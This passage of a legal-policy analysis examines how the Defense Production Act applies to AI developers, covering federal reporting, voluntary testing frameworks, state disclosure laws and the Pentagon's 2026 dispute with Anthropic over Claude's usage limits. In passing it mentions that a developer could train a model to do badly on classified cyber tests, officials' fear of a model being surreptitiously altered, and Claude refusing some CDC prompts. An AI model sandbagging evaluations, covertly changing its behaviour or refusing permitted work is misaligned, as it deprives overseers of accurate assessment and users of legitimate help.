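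BIS could therefore send AI developers another compulsory survey without a new executive order. It would have to meet the two usual preconditions, but the main obstacle is political, because BIS officials work for a president who has condemned this kind of reporting.

On March 17, 2025, Trump notified Congress that he had revoked Biden's order. In his letter, he cited two emergency-powers laws rather than the Act, because Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order on foreign cyberattacks. Trump kept the national emergency declared in the 2015 order.

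### The review of January 23

Revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Trump addressed those actions on January 23 in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House fact sheet says this order revoked Biden's, but Trump had already done that three days earlier.

Trump told his science, AI and national security advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action agencies had taken under Biden's order. They had to identify any that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If an agency couldn't finish immediately, it had to offer every available exemption in the meantime.

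Those exemptions would have mattered if BIS had completed its reporting rule. Repealing a final regulation generally requires a formal process that can take months, but BIS could have stopped enforcing the duty much sooner by exempting companies from it.

### The draft rule that BIS never finished

Companies never had to file the quarterly reports, because BIS had only proposed the rule requiring them. The comment period closed 101 days before Trump took office, which left BIS little time to finish the rule.

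A final rule would have survived the revocation until BIS repealed it, because BIS relied on section 705 as well as Biden's order. It still might not have lasted long, because the Congressional Review Act gives Congress a fast procedure for canceling recent regulations, and Republicans controlled both houses.

IAPP reported that the revocation halted the rulemaking, but BIS didn't formally withdraw the draft straight away. It still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage" in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That agenda came out in September, almost eight months after the revocation.

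The listing is weak evidence that BIS meant to finish the rule. Agencies often carry old projects from one agenda to the next, and BIS gave no sign of returning to this one. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, doesn't mention the AI rule among the pending or withdrawn projects. But the firm was summarizing trade rules, so it could have left out a rule on domestic reporting.

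### The answers that companies had already given

The revocation came too late to affect most of the January 2024 survey, which companies had already answered. Neither of Trump's orders required BIS to return or destroy those answers.

The companies' confidential information also remained legally protected, because the confidentiality rule in section 705, with its national defense exception, applies whether or not the order that prompted the questions is still in force.

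The information has lost much of its value. If the survey asked for the usual one-year forecast, that forecast ended around the time of the revocation. BIS could still use the answers to study how quickly the industry has grown, but it would learn little from them about the models companies are training now.

### Voluntary testing before release

The government replaced the reports mainly with voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first ones in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the new administration's priorities.

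The Next Web linked the expansion to officials' national security fears about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

CAISI has no statutory authority to demand a model, and it doesn't decide whether a company may release one. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, but that their findings could influence when and how a company released its model.

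The agreements still give CAISI officials access to the model, which Biden's reporting duty did not, so they can run tests that the company hasn't. Under Biden's order, a company that hadn't run a test had no result to report.

The government might argue that section 705 already allows officials to run a developer's model, because it lets them inspect a firm's "property" and running a model could be a way of inspecting it. A developer could reply that asking a model new questions is an experiment, which produces evidence that didn't exist before. The voluntary agreements let both sides avoid that dispute.

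### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models, which it calls "covered frontier models".

The order provides for a process with three main steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations.
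2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days are therefore counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on November 1 and to everyone else on December 1, government access could start on October 2, 60 days before the public release.

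An earlier draft of the order would have provided up to 90 days of access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms, while others wanted the framework to be mandatory.

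The order also contains a disclaimer that its section on frontier models does not let officials require developers to get a license or other government approval before they build or release a new AI model.

That disclaimer doesn't rule out compulsory reporting. Requiring a company to answer questions is different from requiring it to get a license, and the disclaimer applies only to one section of one order. It doesn't change BIS's authority under section 705.

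The classified test is also narrower than Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and the evasion of human control. The test might not cover a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Trump partly addressed this gap at the end of September by signing a separate deal with technology companies on voluntary safety rules. The rules include biosecurity measures, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

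### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration completed the framework in early August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). It went over the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments.

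The public can read only the June order, which gives the framework's purpose, the agencies involved and the 30-day limit. It doesn't give the score at which a model becomes covered, because the test is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that independent, federally funded research centers assess the models, with the government keeping the final decision.

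Several critics regard the framework as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported the fear that officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

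A license normally means that a company can't release a product without permission. The June order doesn't give officials that power, and the unpublished text could hardly create it, since an agency can't impose a binding duty through a voluntary agreement. But a company might still feel unable to refuse if it wants federal contracts or worries that officials will recommend its competitors to trusted partners.

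The government also has other powers. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (July 2026) reported that BIS had suspended an Anthropic model. BIS probably used its authority over exports, since the report appeared in a trade law newsletter. A developer that knows BIS can do this has more reason to cooperate with a formally voluntary request.

This pressure resembles the informal requests that led aircraft suppliers to put military work first in the 1960s. But an AI developer that delayed a customer's access to a new model under the 2026 framework would have a weaker defense than McDonnell Douglas had against Eastern, because the June order doesn't invoke the Act. The developer would have to rely on its contract with the customer.

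Secrecy may also favor the largest companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The government has a fair reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on deadlines, confidentiality and the choice of partners.

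### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two states now require some of the disclosures that the federal government no longer requires. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

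California lawmakers counted fine-tuning toward the total, settling a question BIS had left open. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by treating fine-tuning as a separate run.

A large developer in California must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased model weights
- publish a report when it releases a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments
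- send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury

The company may leave trade secrets and sensitive security details out of the documents it publishes. It also doesn't have to notify the state before a training run. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so officials might not hear about a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

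New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

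A president can't revoke either state law. Ending one would take a court ruling, an act of Congress, or repeal by the state itself. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The state reports could also complicate any return to compulsory federal reporting. Developers could argue that BIS doesn't need their risk summaries because a California agency already has them. BIS would probably answer that only data available to it counts, and that California keeps the summaries confidential.

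### Bills that would create new federal powers

Some members of Congress want to give the government powers over AI that don't depend on the Act. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in 2026, would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. Trump's June order, by contrast, gave the main decision to the NSA.

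In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to consider and amend the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, he wanted to add provisions on containing AI systems.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a tougher approach in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing program. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not legally deploy the model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did.

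Such a law would avoid most of the legal arguments over section 705. The government wouldn't have to explain how a pathogen test relates to the industrial base, because Congress would have authorized the test directly. The law would also let officials stop a release, which the information power does not. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

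### Comparing compulsory and voluntary disclosure

The table compares Biden's reporting duty, including the quarterly system that BIS proposed, with the arrangements that followed.

| | Biden's reporting duty | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters | Five companies that agreed to take part | Developers that choose to take part and whose models the NSA designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue above $500 million |
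| What they disclose | Training plans, security measures, test results and clusters | Access to models for testing | Access to models | Safety plans, model reports, risk summaries and incidents |
| When | Up to six months before training, under the draft rule | Before public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Mainly at release and after incidents |
| Cost of refusing | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison, plus possible contempt of court | No legal penalty | No legal penalty in the order | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
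| How quickly a president can end it | Immediately, because BIS had not finished the rule | Quickly, by telling CAISI to stop | Immediately | A president can't end it alone |

The biggest practical difference is timing. Take a developer that plans to start a large training run on September 1, finish it by the end of the month and give the model to trusted partners on December 1. Under BIS's draft rule, it would have notified the government by April 15. Under the June 2026 order, government access would begin around November 1, about 200 days later and a month after training ended.

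Early notice would have given officials time to ask how the developer planned to protect the model from theft during training. Access in November comes too late for that, but it lets officials find out what the model can do instead of relying on the developer's description.

Voluntary access also depends on a planned release. If a developer built a powerful model and used it only for its own research, the 30 days might never begin. The Biden-era reporting duty covered such a model because it applied to training. California's law covers it too, but only through risk summaries sent to the state.

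Companies can leave the federal arrangements as easily as a president can end them. If a company left, the government would lose access to its unreleased models, but BIS could still send it a compulsory survey. The company would then have to hand over its existing test results and describe its plans, though it could probably refuse to run new tests.

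## Whether a priority order could make an AI developer change its model

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act on Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use the model. Biden had used the information power to ask what AI developers were building, whereas Hegseth wanted to change what a developer supplied. He almost certainly had in mind Title I, which contains the priority and allocation powers.

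### Two limits on military use

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

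In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also wrote that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the military move to another supplier.

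Hegseth told Amodei that he wouldn't let a supplier dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions or object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic had proposed that the military call it in real time to ask for exceptions. If so, Hegseth's worry is understandable, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's answer in the middle of an operation.

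Officials also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied that the company had raised any such concern.

### The threat and what followed

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defense work, or he might instead use the Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

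Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

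Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Act. But he declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. If Anthropic had cut off the military immediately, a rated order on its existing terms would have been an obvious way to keep Claude available. The Pentagon had little need for one because Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

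The Pentagon based the label on two laws about the security of government purchases, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on March 26, but her order left officials free to take any lawful action available to them on February 27, which would include a valid order under the Act (Lin, 2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it in public, and that the older of the two laws covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms.

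The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the newer 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, and on September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

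On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably grant it. The label under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

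Neither court decided whether the Act would have allowed Hegseth's demand. The question is difficult partly because the demand was never precise. Hegseth spoke of supplying Claude without restrictions, while a senior defense official told Axios that the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt the model itself. Rozenshtein separates these two demands from the more ordinary demand to serve the military first.

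### Serving the military first

The government could almost certainly have made Anthropic put military users ahead of its other customers. Rozenshtein calls this use of the Act well established and notes that agencies already use it to buy software and computing services.

Anthropic also had no good grounds for refusing such an order. It had supplied Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. It did so through partners' platforms, so the Pentagon could have placed a rated order with a partner, which would have passed the rating down to Anthropic.

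A defense consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic might argue in court that the Act speeds up production of commercial products, while its military model was custom-built software. That argument looks weak because Congress did not limit the priority power to commercial products, and the DPAS exception depends on whether a company already supplies the item, not on who else buys it.

The own-use exception would normally apply to a model that a developer has used only in its own laboratory. The government could therefore use a rated order to get a released model sooner, but would have trouble using one to get an unreleased model.

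A priority order wouldn't have solved Hegseth's problem. The military already had Claude, and a rated order on Anthropic's regular terms would have given it faster service with both limits still in the contract.

### Supplying Claude without the usage terms

The government's best argument for the second demand is that it would change only the contract, leaving Claude's weights and abilities the same. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found facts that support this argument. Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used the model.

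Anthropic could reply that a software customer buys permission to use a program, so the limits on that permission are part of the product. On that view, Anthropic could refuse the order because Claude without the two limits is a product it doesn't supply to the military.

Anthropic could also invoke the exception for buyers who won't accept a supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". It would struggle to call most of its terms regular, because it had been flexible about them. It would have a stronger case for the two remaining limits, which had been in every version of the military's terms.

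It is less clear that a limit on use is a "term of sale". The DPAS rules put the phrase next to "payment", which suggests that it covers price, credit and delivery. Under a broader reading, a steel mill could ban the use of its steel in tanks in its standard contract, then refuse every rated order for tank armor. It's hard to believe that Commerce meant to let suppliers opt out of defense production this way.

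Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is easier to defend than the steel mill's, because it is based partly on what the product can do. A manufacturer that sells a valve for use below 200 degrees can reasonably refuse to sell it for use at 400. Its limit on surveillance is closer to the steel mill's. Amodei argued that Claude might collect too much, but he also objected to what the government might do with a model that worked well.

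Even if both limits count as regular terms, Commerce can direct a supplier to accept an order. Hegseth would have needed Commerce to do this, but that was a small obstacle because his department and Commerce answer to the same president.

The government could also use the allocation power. Congress let the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and he could argue that unrestricted use by the military is such a condition. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language arguably favors the government, but he also quotes Bullock's view that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

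Despite the broad wording of the allocation power, Commerce's rules reserve it for shortages that rated orders can't solve. Permission to use a model can't run short the way computing power can, because if Anthropic lifted the two limits for the military, no other customer would get less of Claude. Hegseth had also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, which makes it harder to show that only an allocation order would work. The government could answer that Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems.

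Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) defends the Pentagon's position more broadly. Writing about the supply chain label, he argues that a company can't expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse a contract with limits, but it doesn't show that the Act lets the Pentagon impose one without them.

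The government had a plausible case for the second demand, and a court could have ruled for either side. An order would also have exposed Anthropic to a risk that the Agent Orange manufacturers had faced. If Claude misidentified a target and civilians died, Anthropic might face claims over a use it had warned against, with no assurance that the government would pay them.

### Retraining the model

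Changing the contract might not have been enough for the military, because a model can refuse requests that the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. If Claude had refused to select targets, and Anthropic had been unwilling to help, the Pentagon would have needed a different model.

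Anthropic would have a strong argument that a retrained Claude is a new product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, because it can't update a Claude model the way other companies update ordinary software. Rozenshtein also thinks retraining looks much more like a new product than a change of terms does.

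The government could still argue that Anthropic sells a series of models rather than one fixed model. The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view of the military's needs, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had also built dedicated models for national security users, so the government could argue that the company already provided the service of adapting a model for the military.

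As with the toxicity laboratory asked to test an antidote, much would depend on how the service was described. The government would call it adapting Claude for military users, while Anthropic would call it removing safeguards that it had never removed for anyone. Anthropic's description seems fairer, since the whole dispute was about the difference between the two.

The government's best textual argument is that "services" include development work on a critical technology item, and that retraining a model is a kind of development. The government would still have to show that a model counts as such an item.

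But this would show only that Title I can cover retraining, not that a firm must start doing it. To compel a firm to start, the government would have to rely on the broad view, held by its emergency and homeland security agencies, that it may require a firm to supply something new. Baker rejects that view, and the major questions doctrine gives judges a further reason to agree with him.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, writing that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because Congress expressly granted a power to compel in that law. Still,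 judges might be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

There would be practical difficulties even if the government won. Section 101 excludes employment contracts, so officials couldn't stop Anthropic's researchers from resigning rather than doing the work. The Pentagon would also depend on an unwilling company to train the model properly. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that they feared Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" a model to reflect its own moral judgments. If officials believe that, they have little reason to order a new model from the same company. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, which would catch some failures but could miss those that occur only in situations the testers didn't think of.

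### Whether forced retraining is compelled speech

Anthropic could also have raised a First Amendment objection. It chooses which values to train Claude to follow. If those choices are like an editor's choices about what to print, an order to train the model differently would force the company to express values it disagrees with.

The Supreme Court gave this idea some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it recognized that a platform's selection and ordering of posts can be protected expression. Several justices doubted how far that principle extends, and Rozenshtein calls its application to AI training unsettled.

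Whether an order to retrain a model compels speech could depend on what the retrained model does. If the government made Anthropic train Claude to write essays in favor of autonomous weapons, that would look like compelled speech. If it made Anthropic train Claude to steer a drone, the output would be a flight path, and a court might treat the order like one for a machine part. Surveillance falls in between because the model would write reports about people. But few readers would take a classified report for Anthropic's own opinion, which weakens the company's compelled speech claim.

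The objection is much weaker against the second demand, because dropping a limit from a contract doesn't require Anthropic to make Claude say anything. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Lin disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Both judgments were about punishment for speech, so neither settles whether the government can compel a developer to train a model in a particular way.

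### Fighting an order, and the value of a threat

Bullock thinks that if Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and immediately asked a judge to suspend it. Refusing outright would have risked prosecution, and judges can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days. If the order had concerned a contract term, a few days of compliance would have done Anthropic little harm if it then won in court. Retraining a model would take longer, so a judge might have had time to stop it before the new model existed.

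The threat could also have worked without an order. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth only needed the threat to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and that legal uncertainty may have helped him. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work.

Anthropic continued to refuse. On March 4, the day it received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here", but the two sides didn't reach an agreement.

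The supply chain label may now be a more useful threat than the Act. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a developer that insists on limits without showing that it could compel the developer to drop them. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

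A developer that gives up military sales can escape most of that pressure, because if it is excluded it loses only business it has already chosen to forgo. Giving up those sales wouldn't let it escape a valid order under the Act.

### Calling a product both essential and a risk

Critics saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats. An order under the Act would have implied that Claude was so important to national defense that the government had to compel access to it, while the label implied that it endangered military systems. Judge Lin counted this among her reasons for doubting that officials really feared sabotage. She also noted that after applying the label, the government discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

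The best reply is that a product can be dangerous *because* it is essential. A military unit that depends on one supplier's software is badly exposed if the software refuses a task. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On this account, the two threats were alternative ways for the Pentagon to solve the same problem, either by removing Claude's limits or by no longer using Claude.

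This reply is convincing about the contract, but less so about the claim that Anthropic might interfere with its own models. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and Anthropic can't change or shut down a model once the military has it. The appeals court majority answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version. That may justify looking for another supplier, but it makes an order to retrain Claude even harder to explain.

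### The reaction in Congress

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, the senior Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee and its subcommittee on national security and trade, condemned the threat in the committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*. They said Congress had not passed the Act to let Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies" that refused to help with surveillance or "killer robots". They warned that using it this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the law and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

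The argument about the Act's purpose would not be enough on its own to win a court case, because the definition of national defense clearly includes military programs. The political warning is more serious. The Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, and a pending bill would narrow Title I.

Many Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty an overreach, but Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth was threatening something far more coercive. Rozenshtein blames Congress for the dispute because it has set no substantive rules for military AI. He argues that if the law had limited autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military, and the threat would never have arisen.

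### Using the same powers for safety research

A president with the opposite aim might want to use Title I to move computing power from training new models to making them safer. The Act as it stands would allow some of that.

| Step | What it would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Buy safety tests from a laboratory that sells them, ahead of its other customers | Priority power | The tests must serve a national defense program |
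| Put those tests first in the queue for rented AI chips | Priority power | The buyer can take only as many chips as the tests need |
| Reserve some of a developer's own chips for the tests | Allocation power | Rated orders must first have proved inadequate |
| Make a developer spend a fixed share of its computing power on its own safety research | Probably a new law | There is no shortage to manage and no government order to fill |
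| Delay a training run until a model passes a safety test | A new law | Neither power is a licensing power |

The first two steps are ordinary purchases. Suppose Homeland Security wanted to know whether a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid. It could approve a testing program, and a laboratory could use its rated order to get chips from a cloud provider. Some training runs would have to wait, but only because the tests needed the chips.

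The third step, a set-aside, would reach developers that never rent out their chips and could therefore refuse a rated order for computing time. If Commerce made a developer with 20,000 H100s reserve 2,000 of them for rated safety tests, a 146-day training run would take about 162 days. Commerce would have to spread the burden among developers, so it couldn't single out a company whose research it disliked.

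The Act's authority probably does not extend to the fourth step. Commerce could try to describe a developer's own safety research as a defense need and issue a directive for it. But officials would then be choosing the company's research, and they would struggle to check the result because a company could label almost any work on making a model more reliable as safety research, including work that mainly makes the model more useful to customers.

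The government might instead order a developer to retrain its model to be safer, for example so that it refuses to help anyone grow a dangerous pathogen. The legal arguments would be much the same as for removing safeguards. Officials would say that retraining is a service, and the developer would say that it doesn't supply such a model and that the order compels speech. If a court let Hegseth remove safeguards from Claude, a later president could therefore more easily order another company to add them.

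## When the Act expires, and the bill to rewrite both powers

Both compulsory powers expire unless Congress keeps extending them. Section 717 sets the date on which Title I, Title III and most of Title VII end. As of December 5, 2026, that date was December 11. A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Act to 2031 and change the wording of both powers.

### What expires and what doesn't

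The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts four sections from the expiry date:

- section 104, which limits the Act's use for wage and price controls and for chemical and biological weapons
- section 707, which protects suppliers from claims for complying with an order
- section 708, on voluntary agreements among competitors
- section 721, on foreign takeovers

The priority power in section 101 and the information power in section 705 are not on the list. If the Act lapsed, a supplier that had delayed another customer's order to fill a rated order would keep its legal protection, but the government couldn't use section 101 to place new rated orders.

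Section 717 preserves contracts and other obligations that people entered into under the Act before it expired. A laboratory that accepted a rated testing order on December 10 would arguably still have to give it priority on December 12. Under section 706, the government can also sue or prosecute after the Act expires for violations that happened before then.

### Renewals and lapses

The Congressional Research Service had counted at least 53 renewals of the Act by June 2025. Three extensions since then bring the total to at least 56.

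In October 1990 Congress extended the Act by five days and then by another 15, before letting it lapse on October 20, during the military buildup to the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush's *Executive Order 12742*, dated January 8, 1991, based priority orders on other laws, including the Selective Service Act. Training slides from the defense contractor General Dynamics Mission Systems list the same kinds of law, along with the Defense Production Act, as authority for DPAS, so the military has a partial substitute during a lapse. Bush's order referred to "articles, products, and materials", so an AI developer that sells access to a model could argue that it provides a service, which those words don't cover.

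Congress renewed the Act on August 17, 1991, and backdated the renewal to the day of the lapse. It then missed the next two expiry dates, leaving gaps of about two months in late 1991 and almost eight months in 1992, and backdated those renewals too. The Congressional Research Service counts "at least two" lapses in the past 40 years, in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025, but the U.S. Code's dates suggest there were more. Presidents also signed renewals about 11 weeks late in 1995 and 2003, although temporary laws may have covered those gaps.

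Since the 2025 lapse, Congress has extended the Act for only a few months at a time:

| Extension | Previous expiry date | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | September 30, 2019 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 2025 | September 30, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | January 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap law of 2026 | September 30, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The last date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft to extend many expiring laws, including one on sharing information about cyber threats. On November 2, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap was keeping the cyber law's protections in place until December 11. Congress therefore almost certainly passed the matching extension of the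 Defense Production Act.

No later extension appears to have passed by December 5. Lawmakers could use the annual defense bill, as they did in December 2025.

### Does the information power last two years longer?

Section 705 gives the president the information power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", according to the U.S. Code. But section 705 is in Title VII and isn't exempt from expiry, so Congress seems to have ended the power on the same day as the rest of the Act.

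The government could argue that the two-year clause is the more specific provision and should prevail, since it would otherwise have no effect. On that reading, BIS could keep sending compulsory surveys until December 2028 even if Congress never renewed the Act.

A firm could answer that a clause can't outlive the section that contains it. Also, when Congress added section 707 to the list of exempt sections in 2003, it didn't add section 705, even though it amended section 705 in the same law to cover industry studies. It could have exempted the information power then if it had wanted that power to continue.

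A compromise reading would give both provisions some effect. For two years after the Act expires, officials could demand information to wind up business that predates the expiry, for example to check whether a supplier had filled its rated orders in the right sequence, but they could not start a new study of an industry. This seems the most sensible reading, because section 705 covers information needed to enforce or administer the Act, and after a lapse there is little left to administer except old orders.

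The government could also argue that four sections never expire, so the Act is always "in effect" and the two years never begin. That would make the information power permanent, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's decision to leave it out of those four sections.

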